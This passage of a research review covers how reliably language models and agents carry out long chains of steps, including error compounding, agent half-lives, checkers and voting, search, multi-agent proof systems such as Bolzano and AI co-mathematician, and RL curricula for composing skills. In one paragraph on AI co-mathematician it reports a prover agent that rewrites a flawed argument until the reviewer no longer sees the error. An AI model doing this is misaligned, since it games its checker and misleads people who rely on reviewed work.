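The experiment was partly a response to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, who compared thinking models with similar models that don't think on the Towers of Hanoi and other puzzles. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did better. On large ones, both kinds solved none, and Apple's researchers concluded that thinking only delays a fundamental limit.

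Compounding errors alone could make a model's success rate fall suddenly to zero, without any loss of ability. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with 99 percent accuracy per move at every puzzle size would solve 6 disks (63 moves) 53 percent of the time, 8 disks (255 moves) 8 percent of the time, and 10 disks (1,023 moves) almost never.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen and the AI model Claude Opus, objected to the tests themselves. Some of the puzzles had no solution, but the scoring still counted models as failing them. The longest solutions ran into limits on output length, so a model might know the method but be unable to write out every move. The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a long solution can be routine and a short one hard to find.

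The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those puzzles. The objection about output length is weaker because it applies to the largest puzzles, whereas Meyerson and colleagues report that success at Hanoi collapsed after five or six disks, and even a list of 255 moves is not long. The same models could write a program that prints the complete solution, which is better evidence that they understood the puzzle. Giving them the strategy in words barely helped in Apple's tests. Both facts suggest that the models knew what to do but failed while doing it, and Sinha and colleagues interpret the results the same way.

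Newer tests support this reading. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbe, 2026) gave four thinking models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the strategies for two of Apple's puzzles. All four solved much larger puzzles when each move came from a fresh call that showed the model only the current position. Clearing the prompt from time to time, while still letting the model write many moves per answer, helped much less. So the limit that Apple's researchers found depended heavily on the harness, but fresh calls didn't remove every limit.

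### Do agents have a half-life?

Nobody knows how many steps a software project has, unlike a puzzle, where the moves can be counted. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) instead measured a task's length by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. Using data from METR, a research organisation that measures agents' time horizons, he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies when things fail, calls this a constant hazard. The formula is still pⁿ, but n counts minutes instead of steps.

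An agent then has a half-life T and completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T). With a half-life of one hour, it completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Its success rate is 80 percent on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99 percent on tasks about a seventieth as long.

The fit was decent for such a simple model. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50 percent success and 15 minutes for 80 percent. Given the first figure, a constant hazard predicts 19 minutes for the second. Ord thought his curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted the agents' data about as well as METR's, which has two, though he compared them only by eye. His curve fitted the human data less well. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so the model predicts that they would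 complete 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. This may be because people are better at catching their own mistakes, or because the data mixed people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* adopts a later analysis that added a second number, k, for how the hazard rate changes over time. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and a k below 1 means failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The change matters most for high reliability. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete 99 percent of the time.

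But such a falling curve can come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 100 minutes on the rest. It completes 56 percent of 20-minute tasks. A single half-life fitted to that result would predict 31 percent for 40-minute tasks, but the agent completes 41 percent, because nearly all its successes at that length are on the easier tasks. The hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within each task.

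Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the standard curves cannot show whether the hazard falls during a task, and proposes using repeated runs instead. With a constant hazard, two runs of a 30-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of a 60-minute task. If the hazard falls during a task, the second half hour of the long task is safer, so one long run should succeed more often than two short runs both succeed. In METR's data, Zhao finds no model for which this test clearly shows a falling hazard. For five frontier models in an older release of the data, the test suggests a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

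Zhao's test needs strong assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of difficulty per minute. A rising hazard would fit self-conditioning, but it could also mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time. So nobody yet knows whether agents become more or less reliable during a long task. The half-life is still a useful rule of thumb near a 50 percent success rate, but it is risky to rely on it at 99 percent.

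### Errors that retries cannot repair

A retry helps when the failed attempt was bad luck. If the model makes the same mistake every time, another attempt only repeats it.

Pushkin and Abbe found such mistakes in Checkers Jumping, where n red and n blue pieces stand in a row with one empty cell between them and must swap sides. With 13 pieces of each colour, this takes only 195 moves, far fewer than a large Hanoi puzzle. On Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate stayed below 8 percent on every move. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. On those few, it usually picked the right move but then miscopied the board, for example by leaving one piece out of a long row of red ones.

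Voting makes a step worse when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If the right answer has a probability of 40 percent and the wrong answers agree, the right answer wins 23 percent of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and 2 percent when it needs a lead of ten. In the experiments, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14 to 76 percent with 11 pieces a side, but the rate was still zero with 13. GPT-5.2 with voting solved the 14-piece puzzle every time, the 15-piece puzzle never, and the 16-piece puzzle 96 percent of the time. One or two steps that the model usually gets wrong can explain this pattern, but the length of the chain can't.

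When the votes on a move disagreed, Pushkin and Abbe had the model make a different kind of attempt. It predicted eight moves ahead from the current position and from a few earlier ones, and they counted what each prediction implied for the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 80 percent with 13 pieces, and GPT-5.2's from zero to 87 percent with 15 pieces.

A checker protects against systematic errors only up to a point. The checker in the earlier calculation passes 1 percent of wrong steps, so if the model always gets a certain step wrong, the checker will reject it about 99 times and then pass it. Endless retries therefore hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious. A harness should limit retries and treat a long run of rejections as a reason to change the approach.

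The other danger is a checker that makes the same mistakes as the solver. Suppose that nine tenths of the model's errors are random slips, of which the checker passes 1 percent as before, and that the remaining tenth come from a misunderstanding the checker shares, so it always passes them. The checker then passes 10.9 percent of wrong steps overall, and the success rate over 100 steps drops from 89 to 30 percent. Allowing more retries doesn't help, because the checker never rejects the shared errors.

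This is a particular risk when a model checks its own work. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total before each new addition. Gemma 3 models did better at first but then ran out of room in their prompts. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the recheck.

A different model may be a better checker than another run of the same model. Pushkin and Abbe found that the location of errors varied more between the models they compared than between repeated runs of one model. Still, two models trained on much the same text can share a misconception, and their agreement is then weak evidence. A program that recomputes the sum or replays the move on a real board doesn't share the solver's misconceptions, so it is safer wherever someone can write one.

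## How does a model choose which steps to try?

A checker can reject a wrong step, but it can't provide a better one. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the prompt contained the strategy, so the model didn't have to search for its next move. Nobody can supply such a strategy for an open problem, so the model has to choose from a huge number of possible steps, most of which are legal but don't help solve the problem.

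### How much there is to search

With five positions and 100 candidates for each, as in the earlier example, a solver may need ten billion trials if it can test only the finished sequence, but at most 500 if it can confirm each position. Real problems lie between these extremes. A mathematician usually can't confirm that every step is useful, but she may recognize a valuable lemma when she reaches one. If the solver in the example can confirm the first three positions together and then the last two, it needs at most 100³ + 100² = 1,010,000 trials, 99.99 percent fewer than ten billion.

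A model trained on many solutions also rates some of the 100 candidates as more promising than others. Suppose it proposes the right piece a quarter of the time at every position.

| What the solver can test | All candidates look alike (most trials needed) | Right piece proposed 25% of the time (average trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finished sequence | 10,000,000,000 | 1,024 |
| The first three pieces, then the last two | 1,010,000 | 80 |
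| Every position | 500 | 20 |

A model's sense of which steps are promising helps most when there are few tests, but it hurts when the solution needs a surprising piece. If the model proposes one of the five pieces only once in a million attempts, it needs about a million trials even with a test at every position, while a solver with no preferences would need at most 500.

### Branching and turning back in one chain of thought

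A model can search within its chain of thought, without special software. It tries a step, detects that the step can't lead to a solution, and goes back. In depth-first search, a systematic version of this, the solver follows one branch until it ends, then returns to the last point with an untried option and takes it. The solver has to keep track of what it has already tried.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether transformers can learn to search by training small ones from scratch on maps of numbered points joined by one-way arrows. The model received a start, a goal and the arrows in random order, and had to name the next point on a path from the start to the goal. Simple proofs have the same form. For example, a model might be told that mammals have fur and are warm-blooded, that anything with fur sheds, and that anything warm-blooded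 can shiver. To prove that Alice the mammal can shiver, it has to choose "warm-blooded" over "has fur", which requires looking a step further.

The lookahead is the number of steps a solver must look ahead to pick the right branch. Randomly drawn maps rarely need a large lookahead, and a model trained on them was right 93 percent of the time at a lookahead of four but only 26 percent at five. When Saparov and colleagues balanced the training data so that every lookahead up to 20 was equally common, accuracy was at least 96 percent at every lookahead in that range. A model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 handled 13 and 14, but at 17 it was right about half the time.

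They then examined the computation inside the successful models. For every point on the map, the models built up a record of the other points reachable from it, rather than following one path at a time. Each layer merged these records. If one layer has recorded that point 3 is reachable from point 1 and point 5 from point 3, the next layer can record that point 5 is reachable from point 1. Merging records this way can double the distance covered with each layer.

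But training succeeded less often as the maps grew. Increasing the model from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters did not help, and neither did letting it write out a depth-first search, although that version needed fewer layers. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would not teach future transformers to search robustly. They did not rule out better results from much larger models or from a curriculum that moves from easy problems to hard ones.

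Theoretical work has since supported the idea of choosing the training problems carefully. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search, including backtracking, from suitable examples and then apply it to new maps. It also shows how a transformer with k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 129 steps for ten layers. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that can't see the map and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. The model learns to backtrack if its training begins with trees one level deep and then moves to two levels, and the skill carries over to deeper trees. If some branches are more likely to hold the goal and reaching it sooner brings a larger reward, the model learns to try those branches first.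 These proofs show that the transformer design doesn't itself rule out learning to search, but they cover only small, simplified transformers and don't describe how a frontier model searches.

Larger models also reached a limit in tests, but at longer lookaheads. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tested models on an existing set of map problems. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 found a valid path in 99 and 96 percent of them, compared with 75 percent for GPT-4o and 79 percent for DeepSeek-V3. But these problems needed an average lookahead of less than two. On new problems with lookaheads of up to 800, every model's accuracy eventually collapsed, and it collapsed at shorter lookaheads when there were more branches.

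Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning in 20 cases where it wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 overlooked an arrow it had mentioned earlier, then searched the remaining branches correctly and found nothing. So a failed search may come from one misread line rather than a poor method. These models are old now, and the collapse probably starts later in current ones.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports more favourable results. Gemini models find plans close to the shortest possible for block-stacking puzzles, at sizes where conventional search programs run out of time or memory. The paper suggests that the model partly "senses" the right path without going through the alternatives. That would correspond to the right-hand column of the table, though good plans alone can't show how the model found them.

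### Many attempts, or one growing tree

Repeated sampling moves the search outside the chain of thought. The model writes many complete answers independently, and a checker picks one that passes or the one with the highest score. This is easy to run in parallel, but as in the top row of the table, an attempt with four right pieces and one wrong piece is discarded, and the next attempt starts from scratch.

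Tree search keeps good partial solutions and continues from them, which requires a sensible unit for a step. *Dynamic decomposition Improves Inference Scaling (DISC)* estimates that there are about 100,000 possible tokens at each point and more than 1,000 tokens in a solution. A tree that branched at every token would have at least 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ branches.

The paper's method adjusts the length of each step based on results. It samples several complete solutions, scores them, and keeps roughly the first fifth of the best one. It then samples new endings for that fragment. If they look more likely to beat the best score so far, the fragment becomes the new starting point. Otherwise, the method tries a shorter fragment. As a result, it takes long steps where the problem is easy and uses more of its attempts on the difficult parts. On coding and mathematics problems, accuracy was 5 to 10 percent higher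 than with simpler methods at almost every budget, although the models included GPT-4o mini and others that are now dated.

The basic version never reconsiders a fragment it has accepted. Beam search keeps several partial solutions, which reduces the risk of getting stuck with a bad fragment. Monte Carlo tree search, known from the Go program AlphaGo, tries branches that have done well more often while still trying others. It did better than beam search in the paper's tests.

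All of these methods need a way to score unfinished work, and the paper's method does this by finishing the work many times. This is practical for a short program with a test suite, but much less so for a proof that takes hours to write and days to check.

Steps can also be calls to tools. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes a chemistry agent called CheMatAgent that uses tree search to choose among 137 external tools. There are about 48 billion possible sequences of five calls. Picking the best-looking tool each time is unreliable because the right choice may depend on a result the agent doesn't have yet. Only nine works in the survey's collection use search for planning, which is the most compute-intensive approach, according to the survey.

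### Evolving programs

For some problems, every attempt gets a meaningful score. The card game Set has 81 cards with four features each, and three cards form a set if each feature is the same on all three or different on all three. At most 20 cards can lie on the table without a set among them. Finding this maximum for cards with more features is known as the cap set problem, and the number of possible collections soon becomes far too large to check one by one.

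FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, searches for a short program that builds a good collection. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, by Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, presents a version that mathematicians can use without special hardware. A person writes one function that enforces the rules, for example by going through the cards in some order and adding each card that doesn't complete a set. The language model writes a second function, which decides the order. Every collection is valid no matter what the model writes, and a better order gives a larger collection.

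The system keeps the programs with the best scores, shows a few of them to the model, and asks for a new one. This is a form of evolution in which the language model supplies the mutations. Several populations develop separately so that one early success doesn't take over all of them, and the system occasionally replaces the worst populations with survivors from the others. The score signals progress because a program that finds 18 cards is a better starting point than one that finds 17.

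AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's system from 2025, applies the same principle, and other groups have since built similar systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. People still do part of the searching. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) report in *AI co-mathematician* that AlphaEvolve's users spend considerable effort deciding exactly which problem to pose, and often try smaller runs or related problems first.

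The paper also describes a case in which evolutionary search gave only a partial result. The mathematician Gergely Bérczi wanted to prove that the coefficients in a certain expansion are always positive and follow a regular pattern. AlphaEvolve failed on the harder cases, but its output suggested a formula for calculating each coefficient from earlier ones. Bérczi included this in a briefing for a different system, which then produced proofs of two of his conjectures. Mathematicians were still checking the proofs in detail when the paper appeared.

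### Proposing, criticising and revising proofs

An unfinished proof has no score like the number of cards on the table. The systems that search for proofs in ordinary mathematical language therefore use other model calls as critics. Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, describe an open-source system of this kind. It works in rounds:

1. Give each prover the problem and three shared documents, which hold notes, detailed proofs and the current outcome.
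2. Let the provers work at the same time without seeing one another's answers.
3. Send all the answers to a verifier, which looks for unjustified steps and decides what to keep.
4. Update the shared documents as the verifier directs.
5. Have a summarizer record the progress and the remaining questions.
6. Start another round if the budget allows.

The provers may try to solve the whole problem, prove a special case, or look for a counterexample. The documents also record failed approaches so that later rounds can avoid them. But the verifier is only another language model. If it accepts a false lemma, the lemma goes into the documents, where later calls may repeat it in increasingly confident terms.

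Experts first used Bolzano on eight problems they chose, sometimes giving it strategic advice. Specialists checked all eight proofs, and Zámečník and colleagues rate six as publishable. They then ran the system, without guiding it on individual problems, on about 3,800 open problems that other models had extracted from research papers. It used GPT-5.5 for four rounds or GPT-5.6 Sol for two, and could not search the web or run code. Of the outputs, 485 looked promising enough for a person to assess, and about 214 seem to have solved their problem.

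The figure of 214 is mostly an estimate, based partly on assessments by language models. The firm results are four answers to questions from papers at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The papers' authors confirmed all four, although for two they reviewed only the main idea. One of the four compares two ways of computing a function with matrices. One needs 2m rows and the other needs exactly m × 2^m, so for m = 10 they need 20 and 10,240 rows.

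People chose the collections of papers, built the extraction process and judged the results, but they did not steer the individual proofs. The experiment can't show how much the rounds contributed, since Zámečník and colleagues didn't give the same problems to the bare models. The automated runs also used a single prover, so they don't test the value of parallel exploration.

Google's AI co-mathematician gives the user a larger role. A coordinator agent sets goals with the user and opens several workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can call on agents that search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Ordinary software enforces some rules. A coding agent can't mark its work as finished until the tests pass, and a report isn't final until every reviewer agent approves it. If a workstream gets stuck, the system prompts the user for help.

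Marc Lackenby used it on a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions about groups. One can describe a group by generators and equations that they must satisfy. For example, the generator a and the equation a⁵ = 1 describe a group with five elements. Without the equation, the powers of a never repeat, so the group is infinite. The question was whether every finite group has a description in which deleting any one equation makes the group infinite.

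The system started one attempt to prove this and another to disprove it. A coding agent found two descriptions that lacked the property, but the coordinator correctly noted that this did not settle the question, since the same groups might have other descriptions. Then a reviewer agent assigned to criticise the report spotted a method that might prove the statement true. The workstream changed direction and wrote up a proof, but a reviewer found a gap in it. Lackenby read the rejected draft, saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and knew how to fill the gap. The system completed the proof, and Lackenby generalized it.

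This proof depended on a critic that could also propose steps, and on a person who saw value in a draft that had failed its check. The model's first plan would not have found it, nor would an automatic choice among finished attempts. The proof is also a selected success, and Zheng and colleagues say other users found the system less effective.

They describe two ways in which the cycle of criticism goes wrong. Sometimes the prover can't repair an argument but keeps rewriting it until the reviewer no longer sees the error. At other times, the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with every revision. A human who reads only the final version may have more trouble finding the mistake than if nobody had criticised the draft.

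For a more objective measure, the research organisation Epoch AI ran the AI co-mathematician on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers. It solved 23 of 48, or 48 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, had scored 19 percent in Epoch's usual test. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the AI co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, while the usual test limits tokens. Better organisation and more computing probably both contributed, but the result doesn't show how much each did.

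### Are the models mismanaged geniuses?

The jump from 19 to 48 percent fits the "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis of Zhang and colleagues. If models already have nearly all the necessary abilities, reorganising the calls to them should raise scores sharply without changing the models themselves.

In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab tested GPT-5.2 on 500 of the easier LongCoT problems, and it solved 38.7 percent by itself. They then put it into a recursive language model, a harness in which the model writes code to split up a problem and can hand the parts to further model calls. This raised the total to 50.6 percent, though the gain was very uneven.

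| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | In the recursive harness |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% |

In chess and logic, the model could write a program to solve the puzzle instead of reasoning through it. In mathematics and computer science, it often tried brute force until the program crashed, and it rarely checked what the further calls returned. Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code, a coding agent, read the records of these runs and write advice for the harness. With the advice, the total reached 65.6 percent. Knowing how to split the problem was not enough, since similar advice without the harness generally made GPT-5.2 slightly worse.

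This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 could do more than its first score suggested, but weaker evidence that models need only better management. The advice came from failures on the same 500 problems, so it may not help as much on new ones. It also explained the structure of the problems and included a worked example, which gave away part of what a solver should have to find. The harness at first made results in two subjects much worse, so more organisation doesn't always help.

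Organising a small model's attempts can improve its results, but the model's size still matters. *GAVEL* (2026) tests two Qwen models on long plans. Returning failed plans to the model for another try raised the success rate from 21.8 to 55.4 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 41.2 to 76.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model with feedback beat the larger one without it, but under the same conditions the larger model did better and needed fewer calls per task (2.7 against 3.4).

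Colin Raffel's essay *When will language models be good enough?* argues that, for some tasks, the newest models may mainly save people the effort of organising a smaller model's work well.

A harness doesn't always make up for a weaker model. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested models on tasks that require respecting a set of constraints over 8 to 12 tool calls, and the harness changes it tried did not carry over from one model to another. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), where models have to navigate a very large collection of tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 percent, GPT-5.4 52 percent and GPT-5.4 Mini 3 percent. All three had the same benchmark setup, so the differences come from the models. A harness can give GPT-5.4 Mini more attempts, but most will be wasted if the model seldom proposes a useful tool.

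Zhang and colleagues could reply that they want to train models to break up problems themselves. A model trained this way would need less outside organisation, and its success would support their view of the bottleneck. To distinguish this from a general improvement, we would need to know whether the model chooses and divides its steps better or just carries out each step more reliably, which can't be determined from a final benchmark score.

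## Can training teach a model to combine skills?

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally, because it works by making successful attempts more likely. Researchers therefore disagree about what this training achieves, and much of the dispute depends on a single measure. Some hold that the training only makes existing solutions more frequent, while others hold that it can teach a model to combine its skills in new ways and solve problems it couldn't solve before.

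### Success within k attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. At k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy, and at a large k it roughly measures the share of problems the model can solve at all.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A in 2 percent of its attempts and problem B in 1 percent. After training, it solves A in 60 percent of attempts and never solves B. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success in one attempt. Averaging over the two problems gives:

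| Attempts (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 30% |
| 16 | 21% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is 20 times better on a single attempt, yet it can no longer solve B. This could happen if training samples eight attempts per problem, because there is a 92 percent chance that all eight attempts at B fail, leaving no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, successes on other problems keep changing the model's weights and may make the rare solution to B even rarer.

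Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics benchmarks. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more of the problems with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

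With so many attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning. Of the 25 hardest school problems that the original model solved, 24 had at least one correct chain of thought. The same pattern appeared in code, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts tested (k). So further training can expand what a model can solve, but here the new reasoning came from another model.

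The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that all the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the originals. One of the tests behind it used only two competition problems, with 16 responses from each model. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether much more training would take a model past its original limits.

### Learning functions, then nesting them

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, offer another explanation for the shrinking gap. If a model can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts, training gives it little incentive to learn anything new. They therefore made up a task the model couldn't have practised, using 25 functions that change a string of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another doubles every letter. Applying them to "aab" in that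 order gives "ab" and then "aabb", while the opposite order gives "aaaabb" and then "ab".

Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function separately. It wrote solutions with the definitions in its prompt, then trained on the correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each name meant. In the second stage, it saw only the names and received a reward if its final string was right. One version trained on single functions (depth 1), another on pairs (depth 2), and a third on both. The tests went up to depth 8 and used functions that did not appear in the second stage.

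Training on single functions raised accuracy at depth 1 to about 90 percent. If errors were independent, that model would have got 81 percent of pairs right, but it got less than 25 percent right and almost none at greater depths. The compositionality gap appeared here too, even though the model had just been trained on the individual functions. The versions trained on pairs improved at depths they had not been trained on, from 5 to about 30 percent at depth 3 and from 1 to about 15 percent at depth 4.

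The supervised alternative was rejection fine-tuning, in which the model writes solutions, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains to reproduce the rest. With the same pairs, this improved accuracy at depth 3 by less than 1 percent, even though, like reinforcement learning, it used the model's own solutions and went through several rounds. One difference is that reinforcement learning makes failed attempts less likely as well as making successful ones more likely.

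The kind of mistake changed too. At depth 3, the models that hadn't been successfully trained on pairs mostly failed by ignoring one of the functions or misreading how they were nested. The model trained on pairs with reinforcement learning never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was an error within a single function.

Yuan and colleagues then measured pass@k at each depth. At depths 1 and 2, the gap between the trained and untrained models shrank with more attempts, as Yue's team had found. At depth 5, it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

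The untrained model might still have found those solutions eventually, since almost any model succeeds if it has unlimited attempts. "New" here means that the untrained model is unlikely to find the solution in a practical number of attempts. On that definition, the two results are compatible. Reinforcement learning mostly makes solutions more frequent where the model already succeeds fairly often, but it can also produce new solutions where success is rare and the model has the component skills.

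Another limitation of the string task is that the prompt states which functions to apply and in what order, so the model learns to carry out a combination, not to find one. A transfer test on Countdown came closer to search. In Countdown, a player makes a target from given numbers, for example 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basic skills of both tasks solved 17 percent of the three-number problems. Further reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35 percent, although none of this further training used Countdown problems. With four numbers, the model trained on pairs solved only about 6 percent, and a model that had practised nested string functions but not basic Countdown failed completely.

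Other experiments also found that practice on the parts is not enough, but their results differ on how much preparation a model needs. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 percent on each of two mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases failed when a problem needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models directly on chains of three to five algebra problems. The models improved a great deal if their earlier supervised training had included two-part chains, but not at all if it had included only separate problems. The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan's findings. One possible reason is that Yuan's team started with pairs, which the model sometimes got right, whereas a model that starts with three to five parts may almost never earn a reward.

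### Making the chains longer during training

If rewards are too rare on long chains, training can start with short ones. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) did this with GSM8K, the school math problems that Hosseini's team had joined into pairs. As in those pairs, each answer becomes a number in the next problem, and the model receives a reward only if the last answer is right.

A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was trained first on single problems, then on chains of two problems, and so on up to five. Other copies were trained with the same computation but only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on all lengths mixed together. The table gives each copy's accuracy in percent on new problems.

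| Training | 1 problem | 2 in a chain | 3 in a chain | 4 in a chain | 5 in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Rising length | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

At the start, the model solved a chain of five about once in 28 attempts. After training on chains of up to four, it succeeded about once in 11, so it had more successes to learn from when training reached length five. For a simplified version of this process, Motwani and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length if training starts at full length, but only polynomially if the length rises in stages. The proof assumes, among other things, that the model doesn't forget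 what it learned from shorter chains.

The poor result for mixed lengths is odd. A mixture contains plenty of easy problems, so a lack of rewards can't easily explain why the model got worse at chains of two. Yuan's mixture of depths 1 and 2 worked well, so mixed lengths might have done better here with more careful tuning.

The table also helps to separate skill at the parts from skill at joining them. Motwani and colleagues write the probability that everything is still right after step j as

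sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

where p is the accuracy on a single problem and σⱼ (sigma) is the extra reliability that step j needs because it comes later in a chain. Before training, p was 0.828, which would give 68.5 percent for chains of two if nothing else mattered. The actual 35.1 percent implies a σ of 0.51 for the second step. After training with rising lengths, p was 0.860 and the same calculation gives a σ of 0.79. Accuracy on single problems had barely changed, so most of the improvement came from somewhere else, such as keeping track of earlier results. A sceptic could still argue that the joined problems contain more awkward numbers than the originals, and that the model got better at handling those.

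On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the model still did much better than the original model, even at pass@128. Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. Accuracy on propositional logic puzzles rose from 22.9 to 47.1 percent, whereas training on single problems lowered it to 12.4 percent. The score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 5.1 to 10.5 percent, or from about one and a half problems to three.

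*Composition-RL* (2026) reports similar gains in larger models. Training on pairs of problems instead of single ones raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58 to 78 percent for a 30-billion-parameter one.

### Practising parts or whole tasks

A proof or a program is often more complicated than a chain, because one step may need results from several earlier steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the 2026 study that represents skills as a dependency graph, compares training on parts with training on whole tasks for three kinds of structure:

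- a chain that repeats one skill, such as inserting items into a list
- a chain that switches between skills, such as inserting and deleting
- a graph that branches and later merges, so that one step has to combine several earlier results.

For example, a model might get the list [1, 2, 3], with positions counted from zero. A single-step exercise covers one skill, such as inserting 4 at position 2, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a whole task, the model would then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. One copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on single-step exercises, and another only on whole tasks. Both trained for the same number of training steps and were rewarded only for the final result. Training used problems of length 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30.

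Training a model on exercises usually made it better at the exercises but did little for whole tasks. Training on whole tasks made it much better at whole tasks and generally helped about as much with the exercises. The difference was largest for the branching graphs. Every version of the model was nearly perfect on the exercises there, but the version trained on exercises fell to almost zero accuracy on whole tasks as the problems got longer. The version trained on whole tasks did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

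The comparison is a little unequal, because a whole task lets the model practise each skill several times and an exercise only once. But this can't explain the result for branching graphs, where the model had almost nothing left to learn from more exercises.

The paper also explains why good scores on exercises guarantee so little. Let ε be the error rate on exercises and T the number of steps in the whole task. Then

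probability of failure ≤ C × ε

where C measures how well the exercises cover the situations that come up in the whole task. Even with ideal coverage, C is T, so an error rate of 1 percent guarantees only that a 20-step task fails at most 20 percent of the time. If some situation comes up ten times as often in the task as in the exercises, C is at least 200, and the bound of 200 percent guarantees nothing. In a branching graph, several steps may be ready at once. Single-step exercises never present that choice, so even a perfect score on them leaves it untested.

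Transfer from whole tasks to their individual steps is easier to guarantee than the reverse. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the task, a model that fails 5 percent of tasks makes that mistake in at most 5 percent of them.

Whole-task training brought only modest gains on tasks that needed a skill missing from training, such as handling points in several dimensions. However, the same asymmetry appeared in a small trial with software tools, where practice at making one function call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while practice with several calls worked for both kinds of request.

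### Evidence on new procedures

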